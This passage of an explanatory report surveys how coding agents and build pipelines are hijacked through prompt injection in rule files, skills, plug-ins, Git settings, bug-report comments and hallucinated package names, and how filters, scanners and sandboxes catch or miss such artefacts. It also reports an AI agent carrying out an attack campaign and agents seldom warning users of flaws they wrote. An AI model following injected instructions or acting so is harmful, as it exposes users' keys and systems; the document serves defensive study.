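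The human results that Tonglet and colleagues collected from earlier work also show larger drops in accuracy than ChartAttack did. On CHARTOM, a test that pairs each question with an honest and a misleading chart, people's accuracy fell from 89% to 49%. On CALVI, another test, it was 80% on honest charts and 39% on misleading ones. The difference may be partly because researchers designed the charts in these tests to test human readers, while ChartAttack generated its charts automatically and included designs that hardly affected the models, such as poor colours.

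Misleading charts can affect people and models differently. When charts represented values by the area of a shape, people answered 91.5% of questions correctly and models 7.4%. When charts had two differently scaled axes, people answered 16.1% correctly and models 35.5%. A publisher that uses a model to test whether readers will understand a chart could therefore miss serious problems.

There is some evidence that misleading charts can change opinions as well as answers. Tonglet and colleagues cite Tartaglione and de Wit (2025), who found that such charts could shift public opinion even on Brexit, where many people already held firm views.

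### Reading the table or redrawing the chart

The simplest defence against a truncated axis is to read the numbers instead of the bars. From a table that lists 50 benches sold in May and 52 in June, a reader can see at once that sales barely changed.

Tonglet and colleagues tested six ways to help models with misleading charts. In one, a model copied the values from the picture into a table, and a text-only model then answered the question from the table alone. Accuracy on misleading charts rose by 15.4 to 19.6 percentage points across the three models tested. But two of the three did significantly worse on charts that were not misleading, by up to 8.5 points, because the first step sometimes copied values wrongly or lost information.

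Redrawing the chart was the only other method that worked. It also begins by copying out the values, but the text-only model then writes code to plot them with a common plotting library's default settings, which keep the axis the right way up and space its marks evenly. The new chart replaces the original unless the code fails to run. Redrawing brought significant but smaller gains for two of the three models and no significant loss on honest charts, so it is the better choice when a model is given mostly honest charts.

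Neither method can correct every problem. The table may still list items in a confusing order, and redrawing a chart cannot restore data that its author left out. The code also failed for about a fifth of scatter plots and stacked bar charts. The three models were small, were released by 2024, and had scored below chance on misleading charts. Newer models may therefore copy values more accurately and benefit more from both methods. The experiment tested only how models read the charts, though a fair redrawing should help people too.

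Training a model on misleading charts has so far been a less attractive remedy. When Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues trained a small model this way, its accuracy on their main test set rose from 41.7% to 52.2%, but its accuracy on non-misleading charts fell by 10.9 to 23.9 points, depending on the collection. On one of the two unfamiliar collections, it also became worse at reading nine of the ten kinds of misleading chart.

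Redrawing a chart should be more reliable inside the tool that made it. A spreadsheet or plotting program still has the original values, so it can skip reading them from an image, which caused most of the problems, and show a version with a full axis beside the one the user requested. Someone who receives only a screenshot has to recover the numbers from it first, which may be impossible if the chart has no readable scale or value labels.

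## How outsiders get coding agents and build systems to run their code

Outsiders can attack a generative tool through the material it reads. Along with its user's request, a coding agent reads material such as source code, settings, documentation, error messages and bug reports, much of it written by strangers. An attacker who gets the right text or settings into this material may be able to run commands on the user's computer.

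### How reading and writing turn into running

A model processes the user's request, the harness's standing instructions and the contents of a downloaded file as a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text). The harness can label each part, and the model has learned to give some labels more weight than others, but nothing forces it to. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, conclude that coding assistants have no structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. A well-designed database can keep data such as customers' names separate from its commands, so it won't run a command that someone enters as a name.

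Many files exist to give instructions, so developers can't protect a coding agent by telling the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a file. A project's rule file may require the agent to run the tests before finishing, and its documentation may list the commands for installing the project. An attacker's instruction can look much like these.

Permission to write a file can also become permission to run a command, because many files in a software project control other programs. An editor loads its settings from a file, and a build system carries out the steps in its configuration. Suppose the furniture shop's agent may edit files but not run commands. A supplier's page template contains hidden instructions to add a step to the build configuration, and the agent adds it with an ordinary edit, which it is allowed to make. That night, the build system runs the new step with the password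 for publishing the shop's website.

Let P be the set of things the agent may do directly, f₁, …, fₙ the files it may write, and R(f) the powers of the programs that act on file f. Someone who controls the agent can then reach at most

P ∪ R(f₁) ∪ … ∪ R(fₙ)

A permission screen usually shows only P. The rest depends on the user's other installed software and can grow whenever they add an extension.

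Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot in which instructions hidden in source code could make the assistant change the editor's settings so that commands no longer needed approval. The assistant could then run any command the attacker wanted. Requiring approval for edits to settings files would block this attack, but an agent can also write harmful code into the program itself, which the developer later runs as part of normal work.

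### AIShellJack and the code editors of 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often hidden instructions work on coding agents. Its test system, AIShellJack, contains 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers put each instruction into a coding rule file of the kind developers often copy from public collections. They then asked agents that could run commands without approval to reorganise a project according to the rules.

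When Cursor, a popular AI code editor, chose the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The researchers compared editors and models on one of the five projects.

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen automatically | 83.4% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |

Gemini was easier to hijack than Claude in Cursor but harder in Copilot. A model's resistance therefore depends partly on the harness, and testing the model alone could rank two products wrongly.

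An attack counted as a success if the agent ran a command that even partly matched the intended one. The researchers checked a sample of the successes by hand and found that the agent had carried out the whole action in 89.6% of them. If that share holds for all the successes, the highest success rate falls from 84.1% to about 75%. The rates would probably also be lower for users who approve each command. Most respondents to Stack Overflow's survey supervise their agents to some extent, although this is less strict than approving every command.

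In a smaller test with 20 of the attacks, the user's request made little difference, and between 15 and 19 attacks worked with each of five requests. The attacker's wording mattered far more. Of two less insistent versions, one never worked and the other worked once in 20 tests. The models evidently had some resistance, but an attacker can first try different wordings on their own copy of the editor.

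An agent's ability to correct itself also helps the attacker. When a hidden instruction told one agent to find passwords for cloud services, the agent started by searching the whole disk, found this inefficient and switched to the user's home folder. The attacker needed only a general instruction, whereas someone writing ordinary malware has to anticipate such problems.

AIShellJack tested products from mid-2025, so its success rates describe that year's editors and not their current versions.

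### IDEsaster

In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed more than 30 flaws that he had found over six months in AI code editors and their extensions, including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and Zed. At the time, 24 of the flaws had a CVE number, an identifier in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Marzouk told The Hacker News (2025) that he was most surprised to find several attack methods that worked on "each and every AI IDE tested". An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with other programming tools built in.

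Marzouk named the collection IDEsaster. The attacks combined prompt injection with the editors' legitimate features, which helps explain why such different products had the same problem. A settings file that can start a program is reasonably safe if only the developer edits it. Once an agent can edit it too, instructions in any text the agent reads may lead it to change the file in a way that starts a program.

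Vendors can fix such a flaw by blocking one step in the chain, for example by requiring approval before the agent changes a setting, but attackers can still use other features. Liu and colleagues list several such flaws in their 2026 article. In Windsurf, a malicious file name alone could make the assistant leak data. Cursor versions before 2.0 could follow instructions on a web page, and versions before 2.3 ran some commands even if the user's list of permitted commands was empty. People who haven't updated their editor are still exposed to flaws that the vendor has fixed.

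### Malicious skills

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Developers share skills through public registries. According to Liu and colleagues, publishing one takes little more than a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, built 2,826 malicious skills from 471 known attack commands. Six language models wrote innocent-sounding descriptions for the commands, and each skill presented its command as a routine preparatory step. The researchers then asked two agents to build a simple web app in a folder containing one of the skills. Google's Gemini CLI complied with the attack in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs and Alibaba's Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%, depending on how the researchers counted.

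The agents explicitly recognised a threat in only 1.99% of the 5,629 completed runs, or about 112. Most of the other attacks that failed did so because the agent overlooked the step or mentioned it without committing to run it. In about a tenth of its failed attacks, Qwen Code declined the step because it had nothing to do with the task. Checking for relevance could be a useful defence, since an agent may be able to tell that a web app doesn't need a command even if it can't tell that the command is malicious.

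Yang and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound, because real attackers could disguise their instructions better. But other parts of the test favoured the attacker. Both agents ran without human approval, and the request told them to review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking. A run also counted as a success if the agent only said it would run the command. The three AI judges agreed no better than chance on Qwen Code's runs, although the final labels matched human judgement well. The study gives strong evidence that these two agents rarely noticed the threat, but it doesn't show how Claude Code or Codex would have done.

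Estimates of how many public skills are dangerous vary widely. Liu and colleagues cite a scan of 3,984 skills by the security company Snyk, which found critical security problems in 13.4%. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 98,380 skills, which confirmed that 157, or about 0.16%, were malicious. The first figure covers any critical problem, while the second counts only confirmed malice, which helps explain the gap. Neither figure measures a developer's actual risk, which depends on which skills people install. Attackers can improve their chances by imitating a trusted brand or slightly misspelling a popular name.

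Automated checks have trouble with malicious text in an otherwise legitimate skill. In August, the business software maker Red Hat (2026) described this as the one part of a Claude Code plug-in with no automated defence. A plug-in is an add-on that can combine skills with scripts and connections to other services.

### Settings that run before the agent asks

Some attacks work without influencing the model. On 1 September 2026, the security company Manifold Security published eight flaws, together nicknamed GitSpawn, in seven command-line coding agents. They involve Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. A Git setting can name a helper program that speeds up the search for changed files, and a project folder can include this setting. When an agent starts, it runs Git to check for changes, and Git runs the helper, even if an attacker chose it.

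*The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) explains that the helper runs with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without any request for approval. Many agents ask users whether they trust a folder before working in it, but in Claude Code and Hermes Agent the attacker's program could run before the user accepted, and in Qwen Code it could run before the user logged in. Manifold wrote that "the vulnerability is not in the model", so training the model to resist prompt injection would not have helped.

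The fix is to make the agent ignore such settings or ask whether the project is trusted before it calls Git. According to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, Goose, Claude Code and Cursor had released patches by the time Manifold published. Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build were still vulnerable, and attackers could still use a second route in Claude Code. OpenAI published three vulnerability notices for Codex the same day. Cloning a project with Git doesn't copy the dangerous setting, so the main risk comes from projects that arrive as a zip file or in a shared folder.

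This kind of flaw was also familiar. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) points out that the code editor VS Code fixed it in 2021. The security company Sonar found it in Claude Code in April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it, but it returned in June. Five of Manifold's eight reports were duplicates, so other people had already found those flaws, and attackers presumably could have too. A patch needs an automatic test to keep the same mistake from returning in a later version.

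Anthropic had fixed a related problem in January. A project's settings file could redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server before any trust prompt appeared, exposing the user's access key. *git clone && Enjoy Your New Backdoor* (2026) quotes the security company Check Point's conclusion that "configuration files effectively become part of the execution layer".

### Plug-ins that change after review

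A company can review a plug-in carefully and still receive a malicious version later. To prevent this, it can pin the plug-in to the version it reviewed. Git gives every version a 40-character fingerprint, and the agent is supposed to install only the version whose fingerprint the company approved.

On 17 September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the approved version of a plug-in but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plug-in's online code repository could therefore supply different code while the pin to the approved version still appeared valid. If automatic updates were on, the user didn't have to click anything.

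To fix the flaw, the agent must compare what it receives with the approved fingerprint. Sakis (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* four days later that Claude Code was safe as of version 2.1.179 and Codex as of version 0.146.0. Copilot had no fix yet, and Gemini CLI would not get one because Google had discontinued it. A marketplace can block one variant of the attack by restricting where plug-ins are hosted, but only a change to the agent removes the flaw.

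The attacker first needs control of a repository whose plug-in people already use. AIR Security's earlier research suggests this is achievable. It describes the takeover of repositories behind 925 skills in use, which affected 134,000 agents. AIR Security has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a marketplace that it says was not vulnerable, but Anthropic and OpenAI did change their products.

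Many users lack even this imperfect protection. Red Hat warned that people who reinstall a Claude Code plug-in get the newest version, with no check on its contents. A publisher's signature could show where the plug-in came from, but not whether it is safe.

### Build systems that read public messages

Software projects increasingly run coding agents inside their build systems. When somebody reports a bug or proposes a change, an automated pipeline starts an agent to sort the report or review the code. On a public project, almost anyone can submit either one, and the pipeline may hold passwords that let it change the project or publish a new version. The agent can then have access to those passwords while it reads a stranger's text.

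In April 2026, researchers showed that they could take over three coding agents with text in bug reports, comments or the title of a proposed change, according to VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*. The agents exposed access keys for AI services and for GitHub, which hosted the projects. All three sent the keys out through GitHub, in a comment or a change to the code. Blocking connections to unknown addresses would not have stopped the leaks, because the pipeline needs access to GitHub.

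eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports further demonstrations that followed at the Black Hat security conference. Researchers used prompt injection to run commands and steal passwords through Claude Code, and Anthropic released several patches. They also bypassed Gemini CLI's limits on what the agent could run. Google gave this flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed which material the agent trusts when nobody is present to approve its actions. In Codex, an attacker could leave lasting instructions in the project file AGENTS.md. OpenAI strengthened its own pipelines and now describes that file as untrusted input.

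Patches to the agents don't remove all of the risk, because each project also decides which messages start its agent and which passwords the agent can use. eSecurity Planet warns that organisations with similar default settings may still be exposed. As a precaution, a project can withhold any password that would let an agent that reads public messages change or publish anything.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each message has a 2% chance of hijacking the agent, 100 independent messages have about an 87% chance of doing so at least once. A maintainer may notice 100 strange bug reports, but a success rate that seems low in a benchmark can still be far too high for a pipeline that reads messages from the public.

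People also have fewer chances to step in. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) divides coding agents into six levels of autonomy. At the fourth level, a person approves individual commands or risky steps. At the fifth, the person reviews only the finished result, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone checks it.

### Packages that don't exist yet

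A build system can also download an attacker's code because of a model's mistake. Most programs depend on packages, which are ready-made software from public registries. Jha and colleagues note that models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, a problem known as package hallucination. Normally the installation fails. But many registries let anyone claim an unused name, so an attacker can ask models for code, collect the nonexistent package names that appear in it, and register one with malicious code inside. The next time a model recommends that package, the build system can find it and installs the malicious code.

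This attack needs no hidden text and no access to the victim's project. Until the attacker registers the package name, the agent's mistake produces an error, and the agent looks for another package. After that, there is no error, and if the malicious package also does what its name suggests, the program may pass its tests.

The share of recommendations that are invented doesn't determine the risk by itself. A simple model of the number of malicious installations is

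M = N × h × r × a

Here N is the number of coding tasks, h the share in which the model invents a package, r the share of those inventions that match a name an attacker has registered, and a the share of matching packages that the agent installs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a million tasks produce an invented package 1% of the time, that one in 1,000 of the invented names belongs to an attacker, and that agents install half of those. The result is

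1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 5

An attacker who registers a name the model invented can catch many victims if the model often repeats that name, but few if it invents a different one every time, which keeps r close to zero. A study that reports only h can make one model look more dangerous than another when the opposite is true.

Checking that a package exists offers no protection once an attacker has registered it. A list of approved packages works better because a newly registered name won't be on it, but developers have to wait for someone to approve each legitimate addition. A rule against very new packages would be less restrictive, but an attacker could register a name and wait until the package is old enough to be allowed.

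The name can also come from something the agent reads. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes research on software that agents installed because vendors' documentation named it. The researchers used a beacon that reported each installation to them, and traced installations to agents including Claude, Codex and Hermes. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that "agents treat vendor docs as ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question the documentation either. The research shows that agents on real company networks will install software nobody there has checked, though it isn't evidence about invented names.

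### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who tested their own systems or reported flaws to vendors, so it shows that attacks are possible but not how often criminals use them. The following cases involve real attackers.

| Case | What the attacker did | Known victims |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's coding assistant, 2025 | Planted a prompt to wipe users' files | None, according to Amazon |
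| Hackerbot-Claw, early 2026 | Broke into the build pipelines of open-source projects | The projects concerned |
| Instruction file for Codex, October 2026 | Tried to make the agent install a malicious package | Unclear |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor, October 2026 | Distributed a malicious copy of the extension | Up to 5,000 users |

The Cursor attack has the clearest count of victims, at most 5,000 users according to Cursor's *Security notice*, which also says that Anthropic had not made the malicious version. An updated notice, Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, identifies two malicious versions, which were available for about 11 hours on 29 October. They collected information about the computer and tried to install a backdoor, a hidden way for the attackers to return. Because of an error in the attackers' code, the backdoor could work only in the rare cases where Cursor was running with administrator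 rights. An Anthropic employee said the copies on the company's official channels were safe, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026).

The attackers used a stolen password or key to publish their version in Cursor's marketplace. The extension was ordinary malware, not prompt injection, but records of coding agents' work helped the attackers get that far. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that they first took an access key from Fireworks AI, a company that Cursor used for training and running AI models. The key opened an archive of old coding-agent sessions, some of which still contained users' access keys, and the attackers used these to get into more of Cursor's systems. Because agents read so many files, records of their work can contain secrets that nobody meant to store. Cursor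 says that fewer than 0.05% of its users had sessions exposed.

In the Hackerbot-Claw campaign, the attacker was an AI agent working from plain-language instructions. Cohen (2026) reports in *Hackerbot-Claw* that within 37 hours the agent had found vulnerable open-source projects, broken into their build pipelines and published a malicious extension. The extension then used developers' AI coding tools to steal passwords. Cohen's company, Pillar Security, calls this the first publicly documented campaign of its kind that an AI agent carried out from start to finish.

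The Codex case is harder to classify. The security company Forever Security described an instruction file found in a Downloads folder, where Codex might read it. The discovery suggests that someone tried to use prompt injection against real users, but it doesn't show that the attempt worked.

Criminals can also use coding agents to keep their access to a computer they have already infected. Tenable, another security company, describes malware that searches a computer for Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor and other agents and adds itself to their start-up settings, so that it runs every time the developer begins a session. Deleting the original malicious program won't end the attack if this setting remains, so anyone cleaning an infected computer should check the agents' settings too.

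Prompt injection is probably more common than these cases suggest, because a developer whose agent leaks a password may never find out how the thief got it. Still, the attack with the clearest count of victims began with stolen access keys, and better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented it.

### What vendors leave to the user

Vendors don't agree that every report of this kind describes a flaw. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how tools continue to trust a project after a user has approved it, even if its contents change. OpenAI closed the report on Codex as informational, its lowest priority. Google classed Gemini CLI's behaviour as intended and said it would not fix it.

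Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes a similar dispute over what a user agrees to. In four command-line agents, agreeing to trust a folder also started any MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools) that the project defined. Claude Code used to warn about the servers and let users decline them, but from version 2.1 it asked only a general question about the project. In an automated pipeline, the servers could start without anyone pressing a key.

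Datadog Security Labs notes that vendors generally tell users to open only repositories they trust. This is reasonable up to a point. Developers have always taken a risk when they build a stranger's project, because build scripts run code by design. If agents asked for approval again after every small change, many users would soon approve the requests without reading them.

But the advice is hard to follow when a developer uses an agent to find out what an unfamiliar project does. Heaton describes this habit of receiving a folder and pointing an agent at it. A developer who only wants to read the code hasn't necessarily agreed to run it, and can't tell from Claude Code's general question that accepting will start other programs. A trustworthy project can also receive a malicious update later.

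Vendors have been more willing to accept responsibility when code runs without approval. OpenAI issued its own notices about the Git flaw, and Google changed how Gemini CLI handles trust in unattended pipelines. The dispute is mainly about what happens after the user gives approval. An agent could record fingerprints of the settings and programs a user has approved and ask again only when one of them changes. Editing ordinary source code would then not prompt the user again, but adding a program that starts with the project would.

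## Checking an artefact before it is used

People who receive an unfamiliar project, or a page that an agent has just built, can use software to inspect it before they run or publish it. Some inspections look for malicious code, such as code that steals passwords, and others look for mistakes that would let an attacker in.

| Point | What goes in | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
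| Request | The user's words, sometimes with the model's answers | Openly harmful aims and forbidden subjects | Harmful jobs in innocent wording, the model's own mistakes |
| Source | Code, settings and instructions, without running them | Known dangerous patterns | Faulty logic, missing permission checks, code that arrives later |
| Rendered or compiled result | The page, picture or finished package | Logos, brand names, nudity, violence, files that shouldn't be there | Hidden behaviour, false claims that look ordinary |
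| Test run | The program at work in a sandbox | Actual file changes, connections and crashes | Anything the test doesn't trigger |

### Requests and conversations

Checking the request can save computation by stopping a job before the model has made anything. For image generators, this check is often a small text classifier separate from the generator (*InGuard*, 2026). These classifiers can mistake harmless requests about a sensitive subject for harmful ones. In tests reported in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026), one classifier wrongly flagged 38.43% of 1,600 harmless requests close to a forbidden subject. Reading the generator's internal activations early in image generation worked better. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, this method caught 88.4% of requests for nudity and 85.2% of those for violence, but it requires access to the model's internals.

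A filter can also check the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaced a filter on requests with one that assesses each part of an answer in the context of the whole conversation, which can expose answers that look harmless alone. Human testers found two serious gaps in 226,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older system. The rate fell by about half, but with only two cases the drop could be due to chance.

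Even a filter that reads the whole conversation can miss harm that arises only from a combination of files. Suppose the furniture shop's agent writes a script that copies the customer list to a backup folder. A week later, in a new conversation, the owner asks it to put that folder's product photos online, and it publishes the entire folder. Both requests are innocent and each answer looks fine, but together they expose the customers' addresses. Attackers can exploit this weakness. Hu and Wang (2026) proved in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* that if every piece of an attack looks like ordinary traffic, no detector that examines one piece at a time can catch it.

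*VibeGuard* (2026) describes a leak involving Claude Code that came from a mistake in the packaging configuration, the settings that decide what goes into the published product. Every line of application code was correct, so a check of the finished package has a better chance of finding such a mistake than a review of the code.

Rendering can also create harm. The words "Sign in to your bank" may appear only inside a picture that the page's source links to. A cancel button may be present in the code but hidden on the screen by a banner. A filter that reads only text can't detect either problem.

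### Static analysis

Static analysis examines source code without running it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes three common tools. Bandit turns a Python program into a tree of its grammatical structure and searches the tree for risky constructions. Semgrep compares code with a library of patterns. CodeQL can also follow data from one function to another.

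If the program behind the search box on the furniture shop's website pastes a visitor's words directly into a database command, a visitor can type a command of their own and perhaps read the customer list. An analyser treats the search box as an untrusted source and the database as a sensitive destination, and it warns if data can travel from one to the other without a safety step. According to *ZeroFalse* (2025), these tools often treat every path through a program as possible. This helps them catch real flaws, but it also produces warnings about paths the program can never take.

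Lunghi and colleagues compared warnings from Bandit and Semgrep with separate security assessments of AI-written Python. The table covers working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models in the study. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 9 of 215 (4.2%) | 3 of 132 (2.3%) |
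| BaxBench | 22 of 68 (32.4%) | 35 of 98 (35.7%) |
| RiskyPy | 90 of 96 (93.8%) | 99 of 115 (86.1%) |

The scanners barely distinguished secure programs from insecure ones. On SecEvalPlus, many of the weaknesses have no recognisable pattern in the code. On BaxBench, the most frequent warning concerned a network setting that the task required. On RiskyPy, the last column shows that the scanners did less well than the other columns suggest, and RiskyPy's designers had chosen tasks whose solutions set off the scanners.

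*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports better results for scanners. In a manual audit of AI-generated projects, 82% of CodeQL's warnings and 74% of Semgrep's were correct. The auditors judged each warning against the definition of the flaw it named, while Lunghi and colleagues asked whether the whole program was insecure. A scanner can correctly flag a flawed line but reveal little about the security of the surrounding program.

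Scanners for agent skills have to assess instructions as well as code. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. Adding a small language model made both figures worse. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a Cisco scanner with different settings flagged only 1.1% of harmless skills but caught just 2.5% of malicious ones. No detector in that benchmark combined a high detection rate with few false alarms.

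Using several scanners helps because they check for different problems. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that 81.9% of the skills flagged by at least one of three scanners were flagged by only one. VirusTotal, which runs antivirus engines, flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry had judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. SkillSpector was much better at identifying skills that were merely suspicious, for instance because they requested too much authority. But acting on a warning from any scanner also means acting on the false alarms from all of them.

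A clean scan result is weak evidence that an artefact is safe. *After the Party* (2026) estimated that 24.16% of the skills that passed all three scanners in its study should still have been flagged. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) likewise notes that a clean rating means only that no check flagged a problem.

### How often generated code contains flaws

Published rates of security flaws in AI-generated code vary widely. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) cites older studies that found flaws in 25% to at least 62% of the code they examined. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one test in which 45% of samples failed, and a survey of public projects in which 12.1% of AI-attributed files had a detectable weakness, with the highest rates in Python. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 applications, over 90% of which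 had at least one flaw.

These figures can all be true, because the studies count different things. Suppose each file has a 12.1% chance of containing a flaw, independently of the others. An application with 20 such files then has a

1 − 0.879²⁰ ≈ 92%

chance of containing at least one. The choice of task matters too. Of the working programs that Lunghi and colleagues tested on SecEvalPlus, between 62.0% and 87.3% failed at least one security test, but the benchmark consists of tasks that invite common weaknesses.

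Newer models still make these mistakes, especially when the surrounding code is poor. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a security-critical passage from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to rewrite it. They kept the task the same but varied whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe or unsafe. They then tested the result with an input known to trigger the original flaw.

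With safe code nearby, 91.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's versions compiled and passed the test, compared with 42.0% when the nearby code was unsafe. The average gap across five agents was 35.4 percentage points, but it was only 7.8 points when agents built a new web application beside others that they didn't need to consult. The C and C++ tasks all came from places where programmers had already made a mistake, so the results don't measure how often agents write unsafe code in general. They do show that when a check misses a flaw, agents can reproduce it in new code.

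### Fixing flaws with scanners and reviews

In the same experiment, a short reminder to follow good security practice raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 100% with safe code nearby and to 68.0% with unsafe code nearby.

A review after the work is done could catch more. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents whether their flawed code contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 64.2% to 75.8% of cases. In their original closing messages, the five agents tested had warned the user about the flaw in at most 11.8% of cases, and three of them never did. The researchers asked only about code they knew was flawed, so the experiment doesn't show how often a review would raise a false alarm.

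Lunghi and colleagues measured whether such feedback leads to better programs. One method ran a scanner while the model was writing and made the model rewrite any passage that triggered a warning. Another had the model criticise and revise its finished program without a scanner. These are the results for DeepSeek on RiskyPy.

| Method | Working and secure | Output compared with no checking |
|---|---|---|
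| No checking | 52.5% | 1 |
| Scanner warnings during writing | 64.4% | 1.7 times |
| Model criticises its own work | 63.5% | 18.3 times |

The model improved almost as much without the scanner, so the scanner's main advantage was lower cost. Neither method significantly improved the two older Qwen models. On BaxBench, scanner warnings reduced the share of DeepSeek's applications that were both working and secure from 38.9% to 28.6%. The models removed the required network setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first.

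The size of the gain also depends on how it is measured. On RiskyPy, the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and set off no scanner rose from 10.0% to 57.1%, far more than the 12-point gain in the table. A company that uses the same scanner to guide its agent and to grade the result will overestimate the benefit. The smaller gain is also uncertain because it relies on an AI judge, and two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 66% of them.

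A language model may be more useful for sorting a scanner's warnings. *ZeroFalse* found that models could remove many false alarms without discarding warnings about real flaws.

### Images and rendered pages

An image classifier scores a picture for each kind of content, such as violence, and flags the picture if any score passes a threshold. Text recognition converts writing in a picture into text that another program can search. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared three moderation systems with human judgements of 1,500 AI-generated images. The table covers two of the systems.

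| Content | OpenAI: harmful images caught | OpenAI: alarms that were right | Amazon: harmful images caught | Amazon: alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 30.4% | 98.2% | 70.7% | 64.7% |
| Violence | 68.6% | 93.4% | 63.4% | 93.7% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% | 93.3% | 64.9% | 17.5% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 100% |

Some of the misses result from where the threshold is set. OpenAI's system gave self-harm images higher scores than other images about 95% of the time, so a lower threshold would catch many more of them but also raise more false alarms. The results for hate speech are harder to improve because OpenAI's system has no specific category for it, and an image's meaning often depends on a combination of symbols, setting and words. Giakoumoglou and colleagues add that misspelt or distorted lettering may prevent a system from interpreting the text in a picture.

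The choice of classifier can greatly affect the result of a check. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), three classifiers agreed with human labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the same 400 generated images. None of them would help much with a forged invoice or a distorted chart. Redrawing the chart from its data works better.

A classifer can check a web page for the logo of the company that the page imitates. For *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 models imitate four well-known login pages, then ran Phishpedia, a logo-based detector, on screenshots of the results. Phishpedia flagged 15.5% of the AI-made pages and 53.1% of the pages from 64 real phishing kits. The kits usually include the company's own image files, while the models often tried to draw the logo in code and failed. Text recognition found the brand's name on 84.4% of the AI-made pages.

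This suggests that detectors should rely more on text, but no one could achieve a detection rate of 84.4% in practice, because a brand's name also appears on its real website, in news articles and in reviews. The low rate for logos is also less alarming than it looks, since volunteers rated the imitations only 2.02 out of 5 on average for similarity to the originals.

Detectors are more accurate when they also receive the page's address. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), a GPT model that received the address, code and screenshot caught 93.86% of phishing sites and wrongly flagged 2.88% of legitimate ones. Google's Gemini caught 90.47% and wrongly flagged 6.17%. The test wasn't limited to AI-made pages, and these rates may not hold for pages without a recognisable logo.

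### Test runs

In a test run, a sandbox executes the program and records which files it changes, which addresses it contacts and which system functions it calls. Ge and colleagues recommend judging a coding agent by this kind of evidence rather than by its own account of what it did. Testers also need to define failure. JAWS-Bench checked only whether a malicious program ran without errors, whereas in a security test, testers attack a legitimate program and look for damage, such as leaked records.

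A successful attack in such a test proves that a flaw exists, so false alarms are rare. On BaxBench, the attacks succeeded against 68 of DeepSeek's 166 working applications, including 46 that the scanners had passed. There is no comparable detection rate for the attacks, because the study used them to define which applications were insecure. An application that withstands the attacks may still have a flaw that nobody tested for.

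A test can also miss a problem that appears only at certain times or with certain inputs. If the furniture shop tests its pricing script on Thursday, it won't learn that the discount fails to end on Sunday night. Malware authors exploit this limit. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) notes that some malware detects when it is in a sandbox and suppresses its harmful behaviour.

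### Why most alarms can be false

Rare malicious artefacts pose the same problem for a scanner as rare malicious requests do for a filter. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 artefacts a day, of which 50 are malicious. Its scanner catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

Correct alarms: 0.95 × 50 = 47.5

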